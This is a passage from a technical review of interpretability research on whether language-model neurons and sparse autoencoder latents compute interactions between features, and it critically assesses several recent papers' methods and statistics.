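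Gerstner and Schütze classify these neurons by comparing their input weights with their output direction, which is what the neuron adds to the model's internal state. The class they call conditional enrichment looks most like a conjunction. A neuron in this class has two sets of input weights that are roughly perpendicular to each other. One set is similar to the output direction, and the other controls the gate. For example, a neuron might reinforce the prediction "review" only when the model is also predicting a verb. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons have an output direction close to one of their input directions, and this share rises to a half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class.

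Counting conjunctions from the weights probably gives too high a number. Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons in OLMo-7B in detail, one from each of their classes, and concluded that in three of them both sums detected the same concept. A fourth looked more like a conjunction of different features, since it promoted "when" if time-related words were likely but "when" itself was not yet among the predictions.

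The researchers chose neurons they expected to be easy to interpret, all from the last layers, so three out of six is not an estimate of the proportion among neurons in general. The weights show that most gated neurons depend on two directions and that the product can create an interaction between them, but not that the directions correspond to two features. The researchers left experiments that switch off the neurons to future work, so whether later layers use the neurons' output is untested here too.

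A 2026 result seems to count more strongly against widespread two-feature detection. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a strongly active gated neuron is selective for a single input direction in each of two regimes. Let g be the gate's sum and u the other sum, with weight vectors w_g and w_u. When g is large and positive, the activation is close to gu. A small change in the input then raises the activation fastest in the direction

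u·w_g + g·w_u

Strong activations mostly have a positive g, while u is about equally often positive or negative. If g and u are similar in size, this direction is close to w_g + w_u when u is positive and lies along the line of w_u − w_g when u is negative. The average directions for 300 neurons sampled from three layers of Gemma 3 4B roughly matched this prediction.

However, a neuron can be selective for one direction and still detect two features. ReLU(A + B − 1) is a strict conjunction detector, and its output depends on only one direction. The gated neuron AB gives the same result as the sampled neurons, because when both features are present, g and u are both 1 and the activation rises fastest along w_g + w_u. Inputs with only one of the features would reveal the conjunction, but the neuron outputs 0 on them, so an analysis restricted to strong activations leaves them out.

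The finding does count against one kind of conjunction detector. Suppose the gate acts as a switch with a fixed value of 1, while u varies with the strength of another feature and often reaches 5. The activation would then rise fastest in the direction 5w_g + w_u, which is close to w_g alone. The average directions in Gemma 3 4B suggest neurons do not usually work this way.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also find that a single concept is about as easy to recognise in a neuron's strongest activations as in a transcoder unit's. This fits with neurons that double-check a single concept, but it doesn't rule out conjunctions, since "Michael Jordan" is also a single concept. When they sampled from the neuron's whole range of activations, a single concept was noticeably harder to recognise. Their results don't establish any of the three claims about pairs of features, but they narrow down how gated neurons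 could detect such pairs.

### What later layers use

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, provide evidence that models use the activations of single neurons, not only directions spread over a whole layer. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice and replaced all but the top-ranked ones with their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost fully, and removing only these neurons destroyed it almost as completely as removing every neuron.

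The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the researchers count a neuron separately at each position in the text, so 200 is a very small share. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the outputs of the MLP layer rather than the activations inside it. Circuits built from MLP outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from those activations.

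Some of these sentences seem to require a combination of features. For example, in "the secretaries near the cars", the model has to use the number of the subject and ignore the other noun. However, Arora and colleagues replaced whole activations, so they did not test whether any neuron combined "plural" with "subject". Their study shows that later computation depends on a small set of neurons, but it does not support any of the three claims about a particular pair of features.

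Research on arithmetic comes closer to testing both interaction and use. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski followed up on that work. The neurons fall into groups by period, which is how much the sum must increase before a neuron's activation repeats. If the period is ten, for instance because the activation is the cosine of 36 degrees times the sum, the activation can't be additive, meaning it can't be split into one term for each number.

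| First number | Second number | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.00 |

The contrast is about −0.31, so the neuron's response includes an interaction, but the neuron is not a conjunction detector. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder units that closely match these neurons. Removing those units' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, so the model seems to depend on a response that combines the two numbers. However, the experiment removed all of the units' output, not just the non-additive part, and an earlier layer may already have produced the interaction.

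### Models built from conjunctions

Another approach is to build conjunctions into the network and see how the trained model uses them. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a language model with 125 million parameters whose MLP units are designed to compute products. Each unit computes two operands, A and B, each between 0 and 1. An intersection unit outputs AB, and a difference unit outputs A(1 − B). The main model also blends each product with an ordinary GELU, in proportions that it learns during training.

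The architecture guarantees that the operands interact as long as both vary. But a penalty that pushed operands towards 0 or 1 made most of them constant, and if B is always 1, the product AB is just A. After Oskin added a penalty for constant operands and let the model learn how much GELU to use, 78% of the MLP operands both varied with the input and stayed mostly near 0 or 1.

Removing any single intersection unit had almost no effect on the model's loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats, which nearly doubles perplexity. Either many units compute the same conjunction, or each conjunction is spread over many different units. To tell these apart, Oskin removed one layer's intersection units and restored their combined output along a limited number of directions. If many units compute the same few conjunctions, restoring a few directions should be enough to bring the loss back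 down.

In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the effect, and each conjunction had about 180 copies. In the tenth and eleventh layers, restoring that much took about 256 directions. The combinations that mattered in those layers were spread over 15 to 40 units, and no single unit reproduced them well. Simple properties of a token were an exception, since even in the eleventh layer one unit could detect a line break perfectly.

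The most active units were also a poor guide to the important ones. In every layer, a single direction accounted for 74% to 90% of the variance in the intersection units' output, but in the eleventh layer, restoring that direction recovered only 3.7% of the effect on the loss. A search for conjunctions among the strongest activations would mostly have found activity that had little effect on the loss.

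These experiments show that later computation uses the intersection units as a group, but they don't isolate the effect of the conjunctions. If B is present half the time and independent of A, the average of AB rises by 0.5 when A is present. Removing the product therefore also removes some information about A alone. Replacing each product with its best additive approximation would be a cleaner test. Oskin did not compare the units with separate readouts of their operands. The results also come from one small model design, with a single training run per setting.

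Oskin also installed a conjunction detector by hand, changing one unit's weights so that one operand responded to "king" in the context and the other to "France". The product reached 0.35 when both words were present and was zero otherwise. He argues that a conventional GELU neuron can't do this because it has only one weighted sum. That claim is too strong for features that are simply present or absent, though a product has an advantage when features vary in strength.

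The redundancy is avoidable. When Oskin added a penalty for units being active at the same time, a concept that had involved 562 units became accessible through one, with no loss of quality on the tests he used. He suspects that the penalty weakens the model's ability to combine concepts in unfamiliar ways, but he has not measured this.

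## Do sparse dictionaries miss interactions between features?

Real neurons often respond to unrelated things, and Oskin's model spread its conjunctions over many units, so researchers often describe a layer by the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of by its neurons. An SAE can only add up its directions. Several recent papers argue that it must therefore miss part of what a model represents about combinations of features, and two of them propose dictionaries with extra terms for pairs of features.

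### A latent for "Starbucks"

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector x as

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where zᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant. Each latent adds the same direction whatever else is active, so the interaction contrast between any two latents is zero in x̂.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the word "Starbucks". Suppose an SAE has one latent for "star", with direction a, and one for "coffee", with direction d, and that the model adds a direction g for the brand when both features are present.

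| Features present | Model's activation | SAE with two latents | SAE with a third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Star only | a | a | a |
| Coffee only | d | d | d |
| Both | a + d + g | a + d | a + d + g |

With two latents, the SAE leaves out g. If we add a third latent for "Starbucks", with direction g, the SAE reconstructs all four rows exactly, and the decoder still only adds. The interaction is now in the encoder, which determines when the third latent is active. Adding this latent removes the interaction from the description, just as adding a separate feature for "is Michael Jordan" does, so whether the information in g reduces to single features depends on the dictionary.

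Koromilas and colleagues accept that a large enough SAE can learn latents for words and phrases alongside latents for their parts. They object that a "Starbucks" latent doesn't show how the model builds the concept from "star" and "coffee". This leaves a gap in the explanation but loses no information about the activation. However, a dictionary can't have a latent for every pair. The 16,384 latents in each of their SAEs form 134 million pairs.

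A sparse dictionary can miss an interaction that the model computes, and it can also contain a latent for a conjunction that the model never computed. A latent for a pair is therefore weak evidence that the model has combined the two features. Like an AND probe, the latent can compute the conjunction itself from a layer in which "star" and "coffee" only add. Training limits either the number of active latents or their total activation, so it can even favor such a latent when the pair is common. If a and d are perpendicular and have length 1, two separate latents need a total activation of 2, while one latent that points along a + d needs only 1.41.

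### Another meaning of "irreducible"

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, use "irreducible" in a different sense. Their features can have several dimensions. A two-dimensional feature, for example, assigns two numbers u and v to each input. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes reveals one of two structures:

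- *Separable.* The two numbers are statistically independent.
- *Mixture.* A share of the inputs lies in fewer dimensions, for instance on a line, as when two features rarely occur together.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a feature's two coordinates across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that lie close to a single line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

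The best-known example from Engels and colleagues is the days of the week, which they found by grouping similar SAE latents. Together, the latents in one group place the seven days on a circle. The coordinates u and v of a point on this circle are dependent however the axes are rotated. For example, when u is at its maximum, v must be zero. No line passes through more than two of the seven days. They also changed the position on such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and report that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

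This definition concerns how a feature's values are distributed over inputs, whereas an interaction concerns how a component responds to those values. A linear neuron that reads the circle adds a multiple of u to a multiple of v, with no interaction. Conversely, two independent features A and B are reducible under the definition even if some neuron computes A AND B. Representing a day on the circle requires no interaction, but adding a number of days to it does, because moving from angle α by a further angle β requires cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which contains products of coordinates.

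### Products in the decoder

PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder and adds terms for pairs and triples of latents to the decoder. Up to pairs, its reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ Σ zᵢzⱼBᵢⱼ

where Bᵢⱼ is a direction for latents i and j, and λ is a learned number. Separate directions for all pairs would need far too many parameters. PolySAE therefore gives each latent a short list of numbers, typically 64. It multiplies the lists of latents i and j entry by entry, and uses the products as weights on 64 directions that all pairs share. For GPT-2 small this adds about 3% to the SAE's parameters.

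Koromilas and colleagues say that a linear SAE with only "star" and "coffee" latents can't distinguish the brand "Starbucks" from a mere co-occurrence of the two. PolySAE can't either if the latents have the same activations in both cases, because it receives no other information. Its product terms can add a brand direction whenever both latents are active, but they do so whether or not the text refers to the brand. The quadratic sum also includes squares of single latents (the terms with i = j), which allow a latent to have a curved effect but don't involve pairs.

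Koromilas and colleagues trained ordinary and polynomial versions of three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. They tested how well single latents identify properties such as a text's topic or language. Over the 12 comparisons, the average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 66.4% for the ordinary SAEs and 74.7% for the polynomial ones. They report this difference of 8.3 percentage points as an "8%" improvement in their abstract.

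For each property in this test, the researchers trained a classifier on the latent whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. The classifier doesn't use the products, so the gain shows that adding them to the decoder changed what the individual latents learned. The gain shrinks when the classifier can use more latents. With five instead of one, ordinary SAEs improve by 12.3 points on average and PolySAEs by 9.6, which leaves a gap of about 5.5 points. Much of the information was therefore already in the ordinary dictionaries but spread over several latents.

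PolySAE did not improve reconstruction overall. Its squared error was higher than an ordinary SAE's in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. A perfectly trained PolySAE could not do worse than an ordinary SAE, because it can set the product terms to zero. If ordinary SAEs missed large interactions that PolySAE can represent, PolySAE's error should have been clearly lower.

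In GPT-2 small, the strength of the interaction weight for a pair of latents had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two were active together. The covariance between latents in an ordinary SAE had a correlation of 0.82 with that frequency. The researchers conclude that the interaction weights capture composition and not just co-occurrence.

The first figure shows that the weights don't merely copy frequencies, but the comparison with covariance makes it look stronger than it is. Covariance is computed from the data and rises almost automatically when two latents are active together more often. The interaction weights are learned parameters, and even random weights would have a correlation near zero with frequency. Evidence for composition has to come from the pairs themselves. Koromilas and colleagues asked a language model to judge 70,000 pairs with non-negligible weights, and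 12% scored above 0.9 for matching a concept that the two latents imply together. The baseline for this figure would be the share of random pairs with similar meanings that score as high.

The PolySAE steering experiment did not test the interactions directly. In GPT-2 small, it added the directions of two latents, dᵢ + dⱼ, without the product term Bᵢⱼ. The latents were pairs such as "economic" and "times", and the test was whether a word for the combination, such as "Economist", became more likely. Over 324 pairs of prompt and concept, PolySAE's directions improved the word's rank in 230 cases and worsened it in three. They also did better than an ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of 27 concepts. This shows that PolySAE learned more useful single directions. If the model did produce "Economist" by combining the two latents, its later layers did so from a plain sum of their directions.

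### Predicting what the SAE gets wrong

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looks for interactions in the SAE's error, x − x̂. He proposes that the same activations store both which concepts are present and how they combine, and that ordinary SAEs mainly recover which concepts are present. To test this, he trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the error from the latents.

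The second model has a linear part and a nonlinear part. The nonlinear part gives each latent a vector vᵢ of 300 numbers and starts from

½[(Σ vᵢzᵢ)² − Σ(vᵢzᵢ)²]

with all squares and products taken entry by entry. For two latents, this is v₁v₂z₁z₂. Unlike PolySAE's quadratic term, it contains only products of different latents.

Together the two parts reduced the error on validation data by 23.4%. The linear part made up 95.5% of the correction and the nonlinear part 4.5%, so the products account for roughly 1% of the SAE's original error. The linear part involves no interaction, and an ordinary decoder with the same latents could include it by changing each direction dᵢ to dᵢ + wᵢ, where wᵢ is the vector that the second model adds for latent i. The size of the linear part therefore suggests that the decoder was poorly fitted to these latents, possibly because the comparison allowed the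 SAE only its 250 most active latents per input.

Claflin then trained all the parts together, which lowered the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with an ordinary SAE. He also measured how much the reconstruction distorted the language model's predictions, using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The linear part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. He emphasises that the nonlinear part achieves a sixth of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters. But most of that improvement overlaps with the linear part's, so adding the nonlinear part reduces the distortion by only one more percentage point.

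Effects that are small on average can still matter for particular combinations, so Claflin also ran a 2×2 experiment with texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. A second SAE split the interaction model's internal activations into 7,500 units. He chose the unit whose activation differed most between the four kinds of text (F = 26.72, p = 3 × 10⁻⁹). He then set this unit to several fixed levels and measured the change in the language model's scores for four lists of words, such as "therefore" for formal and neutral, or "totally" for informal and emotional. The effects on the four lists were not additive (interaction F = 5.06, p = 0.027).

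The selection result is statistically strong, with a p-value of about 0.00002 even after multiplying by 7,500 for the number of candidates. But it shows only that the unit's activation differs between at least two of the four kinds of text, so a unit that responds to formality alone would also pass the test.

The interaction result is much weaker. Claflin reports p-values between 0.026 and 0.040 for three levels of the unit. None of them passes a standard correction for three tests, which would require p below 0.017.

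The test can also show an interaction when the model has not combined any features, because its two factors are properties of the output words, not of the input text. Suppose changing the unit adds one fixed vector to the activations, which raises the scores of casual, emotional words by 0.1 and leaves the scores of the other three word lists unchanged. The interaction contrast is then 0.1, even though the vector is the same for every input. In Claflin's data, the list of casual, emotional words did drive the interaction.

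He reports that changing the linear part produced no significant interaction. That counts against this explanation, but a non-significant result in one test and p = 0.027 in another don't establish that the two effects differ. A stronger experiment would remove only the product terms, vary formality and emotion in the input, and compare the model's behaviour across the four conditions.

### Does the network use what improves reconstruction?

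Even if product terms substantially reduced an SAE's error, the network might not contain the interaction, because the SAE's encoder can create one. For example, suppose two features in a layer each have an effect of 1, and these effects simply add to 2 when both features occur. Suppose also that each feature's latent is 1 when the feature occurs alone but only 0.8 when both occur, perhaps because latents compete to be active. The latents' contributions then add to only 1.6, so a product term would reduce the error even though the features don't interact in the layer.

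The linear decoder then outputs 1.6 for the pair. Adding a product term with a coefficient of 0.625 contributes 0.625 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4, which brings the output to the correct value of 2. The term is zero when only one feature is present, so those cases stay correct. A researcher who looked only at the improved fit would wrongly conclude that the layer represents an interaction, because the product term only compensated for an error in the latents.

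An interaction in the activations may have no effect on later computation, and a dictionary's good scores don't show whether it does. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points yet scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. As with single neurons, the way to test for an effect is to change the activations and measure what happens to the output.

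### Do the effects of latents on behaviour add up?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, test whether the effect of removing several latents is the sum of the effects of removing each one. They take the 16 latents with the largest activations on a prompt and remove the contributions of a random subset of them from the layer, leaving everything else in the layer unchanged. They then run the rest of the model and record one number, such as how strongly it favors the correct verb form. They repeat this with 384 subsets.

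Their measure, SAE Additivity Residuals (SAR), is the share of the variance in behaviour that the best model of a given order leaves unexplained. The model for SAR₁ has a baseline and one effect per latent, and the model for SAR₂ adds one effect per pair of latents. If SAR₁ is 0.05, the effects of individual latents explain 95% of the variance.

The main experiments cover six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, at one fairly late layer in each model. The behaviours include copying a name, choosing a pronoun and recalling a fact. For the typical prompt, single effects explained between 92% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model and behaviour.

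Ma and colleagues also tested how well the fitted effects ranked new subsets by how strongly they favoured the behaviour. The average rank correlation was 0.978 with single effects and 0.996 with pairs, and pairs helped in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The extra parameters alone don't explain this improvement, because replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms made the predictions worse in every combination.

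The choice of dictionary explains some of the additivity. As a control, Ma and colleagues divided the same total contribution into 16 other vectors that span the same space. The SAE's own latents had a lower SAR₁ in all 18 combinations. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residual was 0.022 with the latents and 0.120 with the alternative vectors. But even the alternative vectors left at most 18% of the variance unexplained in any combination. Much of the additivity therefore arises because later layers respond almost linearly to these changes, whichever directions the researcher chooses.

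In these experiments, across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, the single-effect model was no more likely to mispredict joint effects on prompts with worse reconstruction. A higher SAR₁ was associated with more of these errors. Improving an SAE's reconstruction therefore does not necessarily make its latents' joint effects easier to predict from their single effects.

### Several latents at one neuron

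Crosscoders resemble SAEs but use one set of latents to reconstruct activations at several layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a measure of how these latents interact at the neurons of an MLP layer. For each neuron and input, the measure identifies the latent that contributes most to the neuron's weighted sum. Every other latent's interaction with this top latent is the size of the other latent's contribution, scaled by the neuron's output weights.

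This measure detects joint dependence, which can occur without an interaction as this reference uses the term. If two latents each contribute 1 to ReLU(A + B), the measure counts the second as an interaction of size 1 (before scaling), even though the neuron's contrast is zero. The measure comes from an attempt to prove bounds on a model's performance using one latent per neuron. In such a proof, every additional latent is a source of error, whether or not its effect is additive.

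How well single latents describe a neuron depends on the dictionary. In a standard crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories, the largest latent made up about 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. Penalizing all the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error.

They also removed all but the largest latent at each neuron and measured how much of the crosscoder's performance remained. In the middle layer, the standard crosscoder kept 10% and one trained with a moderate penalty kept 63%. Both used the same language model, so a large part of the apparent dependence on several latents came from how the crosscoder had divided the activations. A stronger penalty concentrated the contributions further but halved the full reconstruction's performance in that layer.

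The study also calculated Shapley-Taylor indices, an established measure that separates the effects of single latents from those of pairs. The penalty moved contributions from pairs to single latents on this measure too, which is better evidence that it reduced non-additive effects. But the main experiments used small models, and the measure covers only MLP layers.

### When two latents are active together

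Even if a decoder only adds up the latents' contributions, two latents that are active together can identify something that neither label describes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 pairs of latents in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The latents in each pair were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For each pair, a language model received tokens on which both latents were active, along with other tokens, and wrote a short rule for telling the two groups apart. The researchers then tested the rule on new tokens.

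The rule reached an F1 above 0.7 for 37 of the 120 overlaps. A language model sorted these 37 by comparing each one with what its two latents seemed to mean separately.

| Meaning of the overlap | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The evident shared meaning of both latents | 14 |
| Part of what they share | 16 |
| New: nothing in common between the latents, but a clear overlap | 7 |

Another six of the 120 overlaps had no describable pattern, including a pair that was active together 18 times as often as expected by chance. The remaining 77 were each given a rule that did not fit well enough.

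In one of the new cases, one latent responds to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for arranging and sorting. Both are active on verbs that mean add, insert, attach, remove or delete, and a rule for this set reached an F1 of 0.94. Almost none of the overlaps had its own latent, so a list of labels for single latents would leave these combinations out.

The division into 14, 16 and 7 is less reliable than the fit of the rules. The judge classified 38% of the well-described overlaps and 37% of the others as capturing what the latents share, so its judgement didn't predict which rules would work. Descriptions of single latents are also often poor. In a random sample from the same SAEs, only 26% of latents had a rule that passed a test on new tokens. An overlap can therefore look new because the descriptions of its two latents were wrong.

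The overlaps also don't show that Gemma-2-2B combines the latents. The two activations already determine the conjunction, as perfect readouts of A and B would, and only a label for the pair is missing. Zhang and colleagues did not test by intervention whether a later component responds to the pair itself rather than to each latent separately.

### Are additive descriptions enough?

There is a strong case that single effects are nearly enough for small changes at later layers. At those layers, they explained more than 90% of the variance in behaviour, and products made up less than 5% of Claflin's first correction. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each latent's contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine comparisons. This is expected, because a smooth function is close to linear over a small enough range. Additive descriptions are also shorter, since 16 latents need 17 coefficients,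 compared with 137 when pairs are included, and they order combinations almost perfectly.

Evidence for interactions comes from changes that are larger, made at earlier layers, or made to more latents at once. At the earliest layers that Ma and colleagues tested in the three main models, single effects explained only 68% to 89% of the variance. The alternative vectors showed a similar trend with depth, so part of the reason is probably that more computation remains after an early layer. In a number-comparison task in Gemma-3 1B, the unexplained share also rose with the number of latents, from 4.6% with six to 8.7% with 20.

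Steering provides the clearest case where separate effects fail to predict combined ones. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Single-direction effects explained 36% of the variance between combinations. Adding pairwise effects raised this to 61%, and the rank correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779. Choosing a combination by testing each direction separately would therefore often give poor results.

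The benefit of including pairs varied widely by subject. The rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. The drop suggests that many of the pair effects fitted for law did not carry over to new combinations.

This steering result is compatible with the figures above 90% because the experiments differ. The steering directions act at 16 different layers, so later ones operate on activations that earlier ones have already changed. They also add something to the model, whereas the other experiments removed existing contributions. Finally, accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the model's first choice, and this threshold can produce interactions even if the effects on the underlying scores add.

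A high additive share also doesn't mean that the model combines few features. SAR counts a "Starbucks" latent as one latent with one effect, even if earlier layers had to combine "star" and "coffee" to activate it. A layer could be full of such latents, yet removing them could still have perfectly additive effects on the model's answer.
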